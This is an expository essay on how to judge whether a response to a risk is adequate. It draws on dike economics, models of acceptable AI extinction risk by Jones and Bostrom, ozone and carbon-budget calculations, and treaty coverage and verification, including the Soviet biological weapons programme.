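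The choice of factor has only a modest effect on the best amount to spend. Doubling $V$ halves the best flood probability, but this takes only 23 more centimetres of dike and 9 million more guilders. The best amount to spend therefore rises far more slowly than the threatened loss. This is a problem for the Asilomar AI Principles, a set of guidelines for AI, which call for efforts against AI's risks "commensurate with their expected impact". In *Can We Properly Prepare for the Risks of Superintelligent AI?* (Conn, 2017), Nate Soares, then head of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, objected that attention should instead be proportional to its expected usefulness. The dike formula accounts for usefulness through $\alpha$, which measures how much safety an extra metre of dike adds, and $k$, which measures what that metre costs.

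Economists have since corrected the theory. In the simple model, one flood probability stays optimal forever. Eijgenraam, in *Optimal safety standards for dike-ring areas*, calls van Dantzig's solution "both incomplete and wrong" for a growing economy, because a country has more to lose as it grows richer and so needs an ever lower flood probability. The dikes were also weaker than planned. According to TU Delft, engineers designed many river dikes for water levels that occur once in 1,250 years, but later analysis put their chance of failure at around 1 in 100 a year, because a dike can give way before the water reaches the top. Since 2017, Dutch standards have limited the probability of flooding itself.

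The derivation doesn't depend on the hazard being natural, so it also applies to technology. Height could stand for hours of testing or months of delay, and $\alpha$ for how quickly they reduce the danger. The numbers are hard to find, though. Dutch engineers could estimate $\alpha$ from fifty years of tide records, but there are no such records for a technology that doesn't exist yet.

### Precaution

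The precautionary principle is one response to this kind of uncertainty. Its moderate form, which governments adopted in the 1992 Rio Declaration, states that a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage.

The dike figures show why this can make sense even to someone who only wants to minimise costs. Building a dike 2.17 metres higher than the best height wastes about 74 million guilders, while building it too low by the same amount costs an extra 9.5 billion. An engineer who is unsure of the right height should therefore err on the high side. Van Dantzig took the most unfavourable realistic value for each uncertain quantity and arrived at 6.73 metres, but he found this combination rather pessimistic and thought about 6 metres would be safe enough.

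A stronger form of the principle forbids an activity until someone proves it safe. Critics such as the legal scholar Cass Sunstein have objected that it can forbid every option, because doing without a technology can also be dangerous. A society that refuses a new vaccine for lack of complete proof remains exposed to the disease. Very unlikely disasters pose a separate problem. The philosopher Patrick Lin told Conn that a global catastrophe can dominate a calculation of expected losses even if its probability is 0.000001%. People who take such calculations literally could spend without limit on remote possibilities. But this objection is weak when serious estimates put the risk at one percent or more.

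### When the loss is human extinction

Van Dantzig noticed that his method worked poorly for the largest losses. He drew a curve of loss against the area flooded. The curve jumps sharply where the country would no longer have the resources to reclaim its land, and it has a final level at which "the whole national existence becomes impossible". He wrote that nothing more could be said about this part of the curve.

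Extinction raises the same difficulty for the entire world, and $V$ then depends on whether people who would otherwise have been born count. If only the present population counts, the loss is about eight billion lives. If future generations count equally, the loss could be many times greater, and the best probability falls in proportion.

Extinction is also irreversible. The Dutch rebuilt their dikes within a year and learned from the disaster, but nobody can learn from extinction. Van Dantzig doubted whether society should use mathematical expectation to decide about risks it faces only a few times, since gains and losses may not average out over so few cases. Irreversibility also favours waiting, because a society that postpones a dangerous step can still take it later, though people who die in the meantime won't benefit from it.

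Consent is a third difficulty. HSE's limit is ten times stricter for members of the public than for workers, who at least chose their jobs. A company that risks human extinction imposes that risk on children and on people in other countries, most of whom have had no say and can't avoid it by moving away. Even a large expected benefit wouldn't mean they had agreed. However, people who would die waiting for a cure haven't agreed to the wait either, so a right not to bear imposed risks doesn't settle how long a society should delay a technology.

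### Growth against extinction

The economist Charles Jones has weighed these considerations for AI. In a working paper that a journal published the following year, Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, begins with an AI that makes consumption grow by 10% a year but carries a 1% chance of human extinction each year. Another year is worth the risk as long as

$$\delta\,v(c) < g$$

Here $\delta$ is the annual risk of extinction (no longer the discount rate), $g$ is the growth rate, and $v(c)$ is the value of a year of life divided by a year's consumption. Americans value a year of life at around 250,000 dollars and consume about 40,000 dollars' worth a year, so $v$ is about 6. If $g/\delta = 10$, society should run the AI until growing wealth has raised $v$ from 6 to 10.

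How long that takes depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer, which economists measure with a parameter $\gamma$. If $\gamma$ is 1, each doubling of consumption adds the same amount to well-being, and society should run the AI for 40 years, become 55 times richer, and accept a one-in-three chance of extinction. If $\gamma$ is 2, well-being has a ceiling, and society should stop after four and a half years, with a 4% risk. If the annual risk is 2% instead of 1%, the AI isn't worth running for any $\gamma$ in Jones's examples.

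His second model has a single, immediate risk of extinction, after which the AI is safe. The table gives the highest risk worth taking. A "singularity" here means that consumption becomes infinite at once. The columns with longer lives assume that AI halves the death rate, which raises life expectancy from 100 years to 200.

| $\gamma$ | 10% growth | Singularity | 10% growth and longer lives | Singularity and longer lives |
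|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93.4% | 57.2% | 95.1% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29.0% | 30.4% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% | 26.9% |

When $\gamma$ is 2, Jones's figures imply that people today already enjoy six-sevenths of the highest possible well-being. Even infinite consumption can add only the last seventh, and ordinary growth would provide half of that anyway, once the future is discounted. That leaves one-fourteenth, or 7.1%. The benefit of longer lives has no such ceiling, because a lower death rate directly offsets a risk of death.

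If AI brings only wealth, the acceptable risk falls towards zero as the discount rate falls and the future gets more weight, because society would be risking an immense future to get rich sooner. If AI also lengthens lives, giving the future more weight raises the acceptable risk, which can exceed 90%, because every later generation would benefit too. This figure is so high partly because it assumes a fixed birth rate, so longer lives make the population grow faster. In a simpler example with a constant number of births, Jones finds that doubling lifespans justifies a risk of up to 50%.

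Jones says his models leave out two important considerations. They treat a 10% chance of extinction like the certain death of 10% of the population, although many people consider extinction worse. They also compare using AI with never using it, although society might wait until safety research has made it less dangerous. Houlden's extension of *The AI Dilemma* (2024) added the option of pausing. A correction in August 2025 disclosed an error in its code, and the corrected analysis favors a pause in cases the original missed.

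Jones's 2025 paper estimates how much society should pay to reduce the danger. If a life is valued at 10 million dollars, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth 100,000 dollars to each person, more than a year's GDP per head. If the danger lies within the next two decades, Jones calculates that spending 5% of GDP a year could be justified, depending on how effective the spending is. In most of the scenarios he considers, at least 1% of GDP is justified even if future generations count for nothing. But these estimates of what safety is worth justify spending only if someone knows how to reduce the risk. If two decades of spending at 5% of GDP cut the risk only from 1% to 0.9%, the benefit would be a tenth of that from eliminating the risk, and the programme would cost far more than it was worth.

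### The cost of waiting

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), the philosopher Nick Bostrom argues against long delays in developing superintelligence. About 170,000 people die every day, and he argues that a well-designed superintelligence could cure disease and ageing. He compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who must decide whether and when to have a dangerous operation.

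He considers only the interests of people alive now. Without superintelligence, they can expect to live another 40 years on average. With it, he assumes, everyone would have the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, which corresponds to about 1,400 years. If $x$ is the chance that superintelligence kills everyone immediately, launching it now lengthens the average life when

$$(1-x)\times 1400 > 40$$

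This holds for any risk below about 97%. If a successful launch added only 20 years, the limit would be 33%.

The choice is rarely between now and never, so Bostrom also asks how long to wait while safety research reduces the risk. Let $m$ be the annual death rate before launch (1 in 40), $L$ the life expectancy after a successful launch (1,400 years), $P$ the risk of launching now, and $s$ the rate at which research reduces that risk. Waiting costs the lives of people who die before the launch, and gains a lower $P$ and a little more of ordinary life. On his simplest assumptions the two balance when

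$$m(1-P) = sP + \frac{1}{L} \quad\Rightarrow\quad P^* = \frac{m - 1/L}{m+s}$$

If research cuts the risk by 10% a year, society should launch once the risk has fallen to 19%, which takes about nine years from a starting risk of 50%. If research cuts the risk by 50% a year, society should launch once it has fallen to about 3.4%, which takes about four years from the same starting point.

Discounting the future lengthens the best delay in Bostrom's basic model, while a much better quality of life after the launch shortens it. He expects safety research to go fastest once researchers can study the finished system, so many of his scenarios favour reaching that point quickly and then pausing for some months or a few years. The ideal policy would also depend on safety tests, with a quick launch after good results and a longer pause after bad ones. If medicine made people live much longer without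 superintelligence, the best delay could be as long as 50 years.

The results of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* depend heavily on leaving out future generations. In an introductory note to the online version, Bostrom stresses that readers would have to consider other important factors and advises them not to fixate on the numbers. In a reply to comments, he says he wouldn't argue that his perspective is the correct one. In *Full speed ahead*, Olle Häggström reads the paper as an argument for accelerating AI, a position he finds abhorrent in present circumstances.

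The comparison with surgery also leaves out consent. A patient accepts the risk for herself, while whoever launches a superintelligence accepts it for everyone. Bostrom acknowledges that the old and the sick have reason to want an earlier launch than the young and healthy, so any launch date puts some people's interests ahead of others'. Self-interest could also make the choice more reckless. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* finds that a risk of a few per cent could be rational for humanity to take, and that selfish actors who value their own survival should be willing to risk even more.

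### When a response is excessive

Because of these costs, a society can do too much about a risk. A response is excessive if a cheaper one would also reach the target, or if the target itself is stricter than the benefits justify. The 8-metre dike has too strict a target, because its last 2.17 metres cost 87 million guilders and prevent losses worth 13 million. Critics later accused governments and companies of similar waste over the millennium bug.

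For AI, delay can be the biggest drawback of reducing risk. About 170,000 people die each day, or about 62 million a year, which is about 0.75% of the world's population. If superintelligence would prevent all those deaths as soon as it arrived, and only people alive today counted, a year's delay would have to lower the risk of extinction by more than 0.75 percentage points to be worthwhile. Delaying a year for research would therefore be worthwhile if the research lowered the risk from 20% to 18%, but not if it lowered it only from 1% to 0.9%. A much smaller reduction would be enough if superintelligence would prevent only a tenth of the deaths, or if future generations counted.

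A response can be both excessive and inadequate. A badly written law might delay medical research for years while leaving the most dangerous projects untouched. It could even increase the danger, for instance by letting a less careful country take the lead. Bostrom warns that poorly implemented pauses could do more harm than good. A stricter version of such a law would delay more research and still leave the most dangerous projects untouched.

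### What "very small" could mean

Amodei and Lifland both want the risk from AI to be "very small", but neither gives a number. Official limits for other technologies offer some guidance. If a disaster would kill everyone, each person's risk of dying in it equals the risk of extinction, so a limit on individual risk also limits the risk of extinction. The table converts the figures above on that basis. For the NRC's goal, it assumes that 5 in 10,000 people die in accidents each year.

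| Source | Highest risk of extinction |
|---|---|
| NRC, limit for prompt deaths | 0.005% over a century |
| HSE, broadly acceptable | 0.01% over a century |
| HSE, upper limit for the public | 1% over a century |
| Jones, 10% growth, $\gamma$ of 2 or 3 | 1.9% to 4.9%, once |
| Jones, 10% growth and longer lives, $\gamma$ of 2 or 3 | 26.5% to 29%, once |
| Bostrom, launch now or never | about 97%, once |

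The regulators' figures are lenient in one respect, because they limit the risk to each individual and are no stricter when everyone could die at once. HSE has a separate limit for large accidents of 1 in 5,000 a year for 50 deaths. If the tolerable frequency fell in proportion to the number of deaths, the limit for the whole human population would be about 1 in 800 billion a year. Nobody could show that a new technology meets such a limit, and HSE applies its 50-death criterion directly only to major industrial sites.

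HSE's upper limit for the public, about 1% over a century, is therefore a useful first target for judging the response to AI. A response that misses it also misses every stricter target on the list. Anyone who still calls such a response adequate has to defend a higher limit, and the highest limits in the table depend on the claim that AI would greatly lengthen the lives of the people it puts at risk.

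## Working back from the target: ozone and climate policy

A limit on risk is a probability of harm, while a law may halve the output of a chemical or tax a fuel. To compare them, someone has to convert the limit into a requirement on what people produce or emit. Scientists have done this on a global scale for the ozone layer and the climate, following five basic steps in both cases.

1. Choose a measurable quantity that drives the harm.
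2. Find the tolerable level of that quantity.
3. Calculate which paths of emissions lead to that level or keep below it.
4. Add up what countries have promised and, separately, what they have done.
5. Report the gap between those totals and the permitted path.

Both cases departed somewhat from this order. Governments signed the ozone treaty before they had agreed on a tolerable level of anything, and members of the UN climate convention first agreed on a temperature limit eighteen years after the convention was adopted.

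### Chlorine

The ozone layer, high in the stratosphere, absorbs most of the sun's harmful ultraviolet radiation. Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which industry used in spray cans, refrigerators and foams, survive long enough to drift up there, where sunlight splits off their chlorine. A chlorine atom breaks up an ozone molecule and is freed by a later reaction to break up another, so a single atom can destroy thousands. In 1985 the British scientists Joseph Farman, Brian Gardiner and Jonathan Shanklin reported that the ozone above their Antarctic station had fallen steeply every spring since the late 1970s.

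The driver is therefore chlorine, and scientists add it up across gases as the *chlorine loading*:

$$\text{Cl} = \sum_i n_i\,c_i$$

Here $c_i$ is the concentration of gas $i$ in the air and $n_i$ is the number of chlorine atoms in each molecule, such as three for CFC-11 and two for CFC-12. Later versions of the sum add bromine multiplied by 60, because a bromine atom is about 60 times as effective as a chlorine atom at destroying ozone. The bromine comes mainly from the halons in fire extinguishers and the pesticide methyl bromide. Most of these gases last long enough to mix around the world, so a tonne of CFC-11 does the same damage wherever it escapes, and the sum doesn't depend on who released each gas.

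Natural sources supply about 0.6 parts per billion (ppb) of chlorine. The total was about 2 ppb when the Antarctic ozone hole appeared in the late 1970s, and it had passed 3 ppb by the late 1980s. Scientists took 2 ppb from the historical record as the level to return to, because the models of the early 1980s had failed to predict the hole. Those models left out the reactions on ice clouds over the poles, so they predicted ozone losses of only a few per cent, decades away. Choosing 2 ppb amounts to assuming that the ozone layer of the late 1970s was safe enough, since the figure isn't based on a judgement about how many skin cancers are acceptable.

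### Why halving production was not enough

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 required industrial countries to freeze their production and consumption of five CFCs at 1986 levels, then cut them by 20% from 1993 and by 50% from 1998. Developing countries that used few CFCs could delay compliance by ten years. The 50% cut was a compromise between the United States, which had first proposed a near-complete phase-out, and the European Community, which had wanted little more than a freeze. Nobody had derived the figure from a tolerable level of atmospheric chlorine.

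A calculation with one gas shows the problem. If $C$ is its concentration, $E$ the amount that emissions add each year and $\tau$ the average lifetime of a molecule, then

$$\frac{dC}{dt} = E - \frac{C}{\tau}$$

In the mid-1980s the air held about 0.40 ppb of CFC-12, the most abundant CFC, and the concentration was rising by about 0.017 ppb a year. CFC-12 lasts about 100 years, so natural processes removed roughly 1% of it, or 0.004 ppb, each year. Emissions must therefore have been adding about 0.021 ppb a year. To stop the rise, they would have had to fall to 0.004 ppb a year, a cut of 81%. If they had only halved, the concentration would have kept climbing towards $E\tau$, or 1.05 ppb. The table uses the equation to project concentrations over a century, as if each change in emissions had happened at once in 1986.

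| Emissions of CFC-12 from 1986 | Concentration in 2036 | Concentration in 2086 |
|---|---|---|
| Grow by 3% a year | 2.28 ppb | 10.5 ppb |
| Stay constant | 1.07 ppb | 1.47 ppb |
| Fall by 50% | 0.66 ppb | 0.81 ppb |
| Fall by 81% | 0.40 ppb | 0.40 ppb |
| Stop | 0.24 ppb | 0.15 ppb |

Halving emissions is much better than letting them grow, but the chlorine concentration still doubles. Meeting the target required more than stopping the rise, because chlorine had to fall from 3 ppb to 2 ppb.

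John Hoffman and Michael Gibbs made the full calculation for the US Environmental Protection Agency in *Future Concentrations of Stratospheric Chlorine and Bromine* (1988), within a year of the signing. They allowed for all the main gases, for countries that might stay out of the treaty and for growth in chemicals it didn't cover. They projected that chlorine would roughly triple by 2075. Holding it at its then-current level would require every country to stop using CFCs completely and freeze its emissions of methyl chloroform, a solvent the treaty didn't cover. In *Stratospheric ozone depletion and future levels of atmospheric chlorine and bromine* (1990), Michael Prather and Robert Watson examined what it would take to return to the levels before the ozone hole. They found that chlorine and bromine could fall to those levels by the end of the twenty-first century, but only under stricter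 rules than governments were then proposing.

These assessments showed both that the existing controls were insufficient and what was required, so negotiators could see what to add. In London in 1990 they agreed to end the production of CFCs, halons and carbon tetrachloride in industrial countries by 2000 and of methyl chloroform by 2005, and they set up a fund to help developing countries comply. In Copenhagen in 1992 they brought the date for CFCs forward to 1996 and for halons to 1994. They also limited methyl bromide and HCFCs, which are substitutes for CFCs that do less harm to ozone. According to the UN's *Twenty Questions and Answers About the Ozone Layer*, the projections showed chlorine declining only once the Copenhagen rules were included.

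Slaper and colleagues (1996), in *Estimates of ozone depletion and skin cancer incidence to examine the Vienna Convention achievements*, extended the calculation to skin cancer incidence in the United States and north-western Europe. The table shows their results beside the chlorine projections.

| Rules in force | Chlorine | Skin cancer |
|---|---|---|
| None | About ten times the 1980 level by the 2050s | Four times as common by 2100 |
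| Montreal, 1987 | About three times the level of the 1980s by 2075 | Twice as common by 2100 |
| Copenhagen, 1992 | Peaks around 2000, then falls | At most about 10% more common, around 2060 |

The treaty's members could tighten its limits quickly because it provided for regular scientific reviews and lets them deepen cuts in gases already listed without a new round of ratification. The International Ozone Commission's *World Ozone Day 2026* (2026) notes that continuous measurement of ozone fed into those reviews.

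### How the treaty has done

Paul Newman and colleagues at NASA simulated a world without the treaty in *What would have happened to the ozone layer if chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) had not been regulated?* (2009). In their model, 17% of the world's 1980 ozone is gone by 2020 and 67% by 2065, and the ultraviolet radiation that burns skin more than doubles in northern summers by 2060. Comparing this "world avoided" with the real one shows how much the treaty helped, but not whether it did enough. The model assumes that production would have grown by 3% a year. In Axios' *Ozone layer on track for full recovery after UN treaty "success story"* (2025), the atmospheric scientist Laura Revell makes the stronger claim that emissions at the rate of the 1970s and early 1980s would have destroyed almost the entire layer by mid-century. Newman's result doesn't support that, since his model loses only two-thirds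 of the ozone by 2065 even with growing emissions.

Whether the treaty did enough depends on whether ozone returns to its earlier level. Ozone-depleting substances over Antarctica have fallen about a third of the way back to their earlier level since their peak around 2000, according to the World Meteorological Organization's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*. The organization and the UN Environment Programme sponsor the UN's ozone assessments, which come out every four years. The 2022 assessment projected that ozone would recover to its 1980 values by about 2066 over the Antarctic, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere if policies stayed as they were. The executive summary of the 2026 assessment is available, and the full report is due at the end of the year, according to NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026).

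The last two Antarctic springs show why it matters to judge the treaty by chlorine rather than by a single year's ozone hole, which varies with the weather. In 2025 the greatest loss of ozone was more than a quarter below the 1990–2010 average, as WMO (2026) reported, and the hole was one of the weakest since 1992. The 2026 hole was the largest in a decade and the seventh largest in 48 years of records, according to The Pulse of NH's *Ozone hole in 2026 is largest in a decade* (2026). Chlorine had barely changed between the two years, but the polar vortex, the ring of winds that isolates the Antarctic air, was unusually large in 2026. Newman estimates that the 2026 hole would have been 1 to 2 million square miles larger with the chlorine levels of 2000.

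A more serious worry is leakage of ozone-depleting substances used as *feedstocks*, raw materials for other products. Chemical companies may still make them for this purpose because negotiators assumed that only 0.5% would leak. In *Continuing Industrial Emissions are Delaying the Recovery of the Stratospheric Ozone Layer*, Reimann, Western and colleagues (2026) estimate the leakage at 3.6%, about seven times as much. Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026) reports that the use of feedstocks has also more than doubled. If nothing changes, recovery will be delayed by about seven years, to around 2073. The present rules would therefore miss a target of recovery by the 2060s but meet a target of recovery this century. It's hard to say which target governments have agreed to, since the treaty limits production and sets no date for recovery.

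Researchers could discover the leak because measuring gases in the air gives a check on emissions that doesn't rely on reports from companies and governments. At a meeting in Kigali in November 2026, the treaty's members discussed a persistent gap between reported and observed emissions of HFC-23, an industrial by-product that warms the climate. They asked for more analysis and encouraged countries to share data, but couldn't agree on arrangements for new monitoring stations, according to the treaty's Ozone Secretariat. The secretariat also says that countries have phased out 99.5% of ozone-depleting substances. Like the 50% figure from 1987, this measures effort, and the amount of chlorine in the air is a better guide to the result.

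### The carbon budget

Carbon dioxide (CO₂) differs from CFCs in one important way. Much of it stays in the air for centuries, so the warming it causes depends on the total ever emitted and hardly at all on when. This makes the permitted path simpler to describe. For any limit on warming there is a *carbon budget*, the total that people can still emit:

$$B = \frac{T_{\text{limit}} - T_{\text{now}} - T_{\text{other}}}{k}$$

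$T_{\text{now}}$ is the warming so far, $T_{\text{other}}$ is the further warming to expect from methane and other gases, and $k$ is the warming per tonne of CO₂. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN's scientific body on the subject, put $k$ at about 0.45°C per 1,000 billion tonnes in *Climate Change 2021*. The world had then warmed by 1.07°C. If other gases add roughly 0.2°C, a limit of 1.5°C leaves

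$$B \approx \frac{1.5 - 1.07 - 0.2}{0.45} \times 1000 \approx 500 \text{ billion tonnes}$$

The value of $k$ is uncertain, with a likely range from 0.27 to 0.63, so the budget depends on how confident people want to be of meeting the target. The IPCC's table gives budgets in billions of tonnes, counted from the start of 2020.

| Limit | 50% confidence | 67% confidence | 83% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
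| 1.5°C | 500 | 400 | 300 |
| 1.7°C | 850 | 700 | 550 |
| 2.0°C | 1,350 | 1,150 | 900 |

Raising the chance of limiting warming to 1.5°C from 50% to 83% shrinks the remaining carbon budget by 200 billion tonnes of CO2, or five years of emissions at the current rate of about 40 billion tonnes a year. Two governments that both say they aim for 1.5°C may therefore need very different policies if they want different chances of meeting it.

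A budget also shows how delay shortens the time available to cut emissions. If annual emissions $E$ fall in a straight line to zero, they use up a budget $B$ in $2B/E$ years. With a budget of 500 billion tonnes and emissions of 40 billion tonnes a year, a decline that starts in 2020 can take 25 years and reach zero in 2045. If emissions stay level for the first five years, only 300 billion tonnes remain, so the decline can take only 15 years and must reach zero by 2040.

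### The emissions gap

UNEP carries out the last two steps every year in its *Emissions Gap Report*. The latest edition, *The Point of Return*, came out in October 2026, and Mail & Guardian's *UN warns world will exceed 1.5°C global warming target* (2026) gives its main figures. Total greenhouse gas emissions in 2025 were equivalent to 58.4 billion tonnes of CO₂. The report compares countries' pledges with the emissions path that would keep the overshoot of 1.5°C as small as is still possible. The tonnages in the table follow from the report's percentages.

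| | 2030 | 2035 |
|---|---|---|
| Cut required, from 2025 | 18% | 45% |
| Cut if countries keep all current pledges | 5% to 8% | 11% to 15% |
| Emissions required (billion tonnes) | 48 | 32 |
| Emissions under the pledges | 54 to 55 | 50 to 52 |
| Gap | 6 to 8 | 18 to 20 |

The pledges would deliver between a quarter and a third of the cut required by 2035. Daily Sabah's *UN warns world on course for 2.6 C warming this century* describes the required path as cuts of 6% a year, but the milestones imply about 4% a year until 2030 and nearly 8% a year for the five years after.

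UNEP also expresses the gap as warming. Current policies would lead to 2.8°C by 2100. If countries keep their pledges in full and continue with similar efforts, warming would be 2.6°C, and if they also reach net zero on schedule, it would be 2.1°C. That last half degree depends on promises whose deadlines are mostly decades away. Five years ago, the estimate that included net-zero promises was 2.2°C, according to The Brussels Times' *‘Overshoot is not surrender’* (2026).

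Small changes in these estimates are hard to interpret. UNEP's *Emissions Gap Report 2025* (2025) put projected warming under pledges at 2.3–2.5°C, down from 2.6–2.8°C a year earlier, but 0.1°C of the drop came from new methods, and UNEP expected the American withdrawal from the Paris Agreement to cancel another 0.1°C. In 2026 the estimate was back at 2.6°C, because of that withdrawal and because researchers had revised past emissions upwards. Meanwhile, the gap between pledges and policies narrowed, mainly because UNEP dropped the American pledge from the calculation and used the country's weaker current policies instead. A country can close that gap by abandoning its pledge, so anyone who cites a shrinking gap should check whether pledges weakened or policies strengthened.

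The required path moved as well. In 2025 UNEP still measured pledges against a 1.5°C pathway that called for a 55% cut by 2035, compared with 2019. The 2026 edition concludes that keeping warming within 0.1°C of that limit is no longer possible. On the path it uses instead, there is a 66% chance that warming peaks at no more than 1.7–1.8°C and about a 50% chance that it is back at 1.5°C by 2100. That return depends on removing about 320 billion tonnes of CO₂ from the air, and UNEP is unsure whether removal on that scale is possible. It makes sense to plan for the best path left, but a government that followed it perfectly would still miss the original target. Reporting only the gap to the new path would hide how much the delay has worsened the best achievable outcome.

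### Grading one country

The global response can be judged without a view about fairness, because the atmosphere responds only to total emissions, but judging a single country requires one. The Climate Action Tracker, a project of the research institutes Climate Analytics and NewClimate Institute, grades countries on five levels according to how much the world would warm if every country made a comparable effort. "Critically insufficient" means more than 4°C, "highly insufficient" up to 4°C, "insufficient" up to 3°C and "almost sufficient" up to 2°C. The top grade is compatible with 1.5°C.

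In 2021 the United States pledged to halve its emissions from 2005 levels by 2030 and to reach net zero by 2050. The country has since abandoned this pledge, but it is still a good test case. If emissions fell in a straight line to the 2030 target and then to net zero in 2050, the country would emit about 70 billion tonnes of CO₂ from 2020 onwards. Over the same period, the whole world could emit 1,150 billion tonnes and have a 67% chance of keeping warming below 2°C. At the time of the pledge, the United States had 4.2% of the world's people, produced about an eighth of the world's CO₂ and had emitted roughly 500 billion tonnes since 1850.

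| Rule for sharing the budget | American share (billion tonnes) | A pledge of 70 billion |
|---|---|---|
| In proportion to current emissions | 144 | Well within the share |
| Equally per person from 2020 | 49 | Over by 21 |
| Equally per person, counting all emissions since 1850 | −350 | Over by 420 |

The pledge, the physics and the target are the same in every row. Defenders of the first rule would say that economies can't change overnight and that people built them before anyone knew the danger. But the rule gives the largest share to whoever has polluted the most. The last rule holds Americans responsible for what their great-grandparents burned, though they did inherit the resulting wealth. Measurement can't settle which rule is fair. No country could reach a negative share just by cutting its own emissions, so it would have to pay for cuts elsewhere or remove carbon from the air.

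The Climate Action Tracker rates targets both ways. It rated the American target "almost sufficient" against the cuts the country would make at home on a low-cost global path, and "insufficient" against its fair share. India, unlike the United States, would get more from an equal share per person than from a share in proportion to emissions. The equal share would be more than double the other, because India produced about 7% of the world's CO₂ in 2020 but had about 18% of the people. If each country picks the rule that suits it, the United States takes 12.5% of the budget and India 18%, and the shares of all countries add up to far more than 100%. The tracker deals with this by working out what would happen if every country chose a similarly generous point within its own range of fair shares. A country that defends its pledge as fair can reasonably be asked to state its rule, apply it to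 every country and check that the total still fits the budget.

### Where there is no chlorine to count

Both models work because one measurable quantity accounts for most of the danger, physics and chemistry link that quantity to the harm, and it changes slowly. Few technologies meet all three conditions. For AI, some people propose computing power as the quantity to measure.

If no single quantity can measure whether a response is adequate, an analyst can check necessary conditions instead, using several indicators that would fail in different ways. For example, a laboratory's accident record is little help in judging the risk of theft, and a count of its locks has the opposite weakness. These checks can show that a response is insufficient, but passing them all does not prove it is sufficient. An indicator may also stop tracking the danger after it becomes an official target, as production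 figures did once feedstocks were exempt.

If the link from the driver to the harm is in doubt, the analyst should run the calculation under each serious model and report the spread. The IPCC can attach a 67% probability to a carbon budget because it has a measured range for $k$. When experts disagree about the mechanism, averaging their answers would produce a precise requirement that none of them believes. Even the spread can understate the uncertainty. The ozone models of the early 1980s agreed fairly well, but they were all missing the same reactions.

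Speed changes the requirement itself. Suppose the tolerable level is $L$, the driver grows by a factor $g$ each year, and society needs $d$ years to notice, agree and act. It then has to start by the time the driver reaches

$$\frac{L}{g^{\,d}}$$

Chlorine was growing by 3% to 4% a year, so allowing for the five years from Montreal to Copenhagen would have meant starting at about 85% of the limit. Negotiators started well above the limit and recovery was still possible, but the late start left an ozone hole that will outlast most of them. With a driver that doubles every year, the same five years mean starting at 3% of the limit, when there may be no sign of harm. A society that can't act on so little evidence has to shorten $d$, for instance by agreeing in advance who will measure the driver and what to do at each level.

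## Estimating what a response will deliver: coverage, compliance and timing

In an earlier example, a set of invented laws cut a 10% risk of catastrophe over thirty years to 2%. That holds only if the laws apply to everyone, everyone obeys them and they take effect at once. Suppose instead that they reach 90% of the dangerous activity, that 85% of the people they reach obey, and that they take effect ten years late. If every actor and every year carries an equal share of the risk, the laws remove

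$$0.80 \times 0.90 \times 0.85 \times \tfrac{20}{30} \approx 0.41$$

of the risk, or 41% instead of 80%. The remaining risk is 5.9%, about three times the figure on paper, although none of the discounts looks alarming by itself.

The shares are rarely equal in practice. The people a law doesn't reach may be the most dangerous, and if the danger arrives on a single date, a law that takes effect after that date removes none of it.

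### Coverage

*Coverage* is the share of risk-causing actors or activities that a response reaches. People often measure it by counting actors, which can be misleading.

Suppose twenty laboratories work on dangerous viruses. Nineteen are careful and each has a 1% chance a year of starting an outbreak, while the twentieth is careless and has a 5% chance. The chance of at least one outbreak in a year is

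$$1 - 0.99^{19} \times 0.95 \approx 21.5\%$$

A government then makes the nineteen careful laboratories perfectly safe but has no power over the twentieth, which is abroad. It has covered 95% of the laboratories and removed 77% of the risk. If researchers move their work abroad to avoid the new rules, and the twentieth laboratory doubles its work, its risk rises to almost 10%. Coverage by the original count is still 95%, but the rules have removed only a little over half of the risk.

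A country that stayed out of the CFC treaty and released 5% of the gas did about 5% of the damage. But even if nineteen of twenty laboratories are safe, a single outbreak from the twentieth can cause a full catastrophe.

Coverage matters in another way when developers are racing to build the same technology. Suppose a law slows the leaders by $D$ months, while a rival outside the law is $L$ months behind them and keeps its pace. The technology then arrives later by

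$$\min(D, L)$$

According to DT Next's *Anthropic delays training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, Amodei estimates that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. On that estimate, a two-year slowdown in America alone would delay the most advanced AI by at most a year, after which China would lead. The delay could be longer if Chinese developers depend on copying American models, because they would slow down too. It would be shorter if they can steal the models, so better security can make a slowdown more effective.

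A longer delay would require both countries to agree. CNA's *Why AI leaders are calling for a slowdown* (2026) cites an expert who thinks getting that agreement could be even harder than negotiating the Cold War nuclear arms treaties.

### Compliance

Those treaties differed greatly in *verification*, the means by which parties check that the others comply. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, which banned the development, production and stockpiling of germs and toxins as weapons, had none. The Federation of American Scientists (FAS) reports in *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program* that the Soviet Union signed the convention while beginning a massive expansion of its biological weapons programme.

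The Soviet biological weapons programme became the largest any country has run. Times Higher Education's *Will plague and pox be the weapons of choice in future?* gives the usual estimates of its workforce as 25,000 to 60,000 people. Much of it operated under an organisation called Biopreparat. Its full extent came to light only in the 1990s, after defections (Chas, 2022). When the United States and Britain complained to Moscow in 1990, Biopreparat helped write the Soviet reply. Ken Alibek, a Biopreparat official, later recalled delivering it to the deputy foreign minister, who said he knew none of it was true.

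An analyst who judged this treaty by its membership would have counted the Soviet Union as covered. The lack of inspections may also have made cheating more attractive. FAS describes an American disinformation campaign in the late 1960s that falsely implied the United States had a secret biological weapons programme. The campaign may have strengthened a Soviet belief that the Americans had never stopped, a belief that inspectors might have been able to correct.

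According to the *Biological Weapons Convention* article on Kris Yotam's wiki, the convention still has no formal verification. Members have used its procedure for alleging violations only once, when Russia made a debunked accusation about Ukraine in 2022. Verification is difficult partly because the same equipment can produce vaccines or weapons, and a tiny sample of a germ can grow into a large stock.

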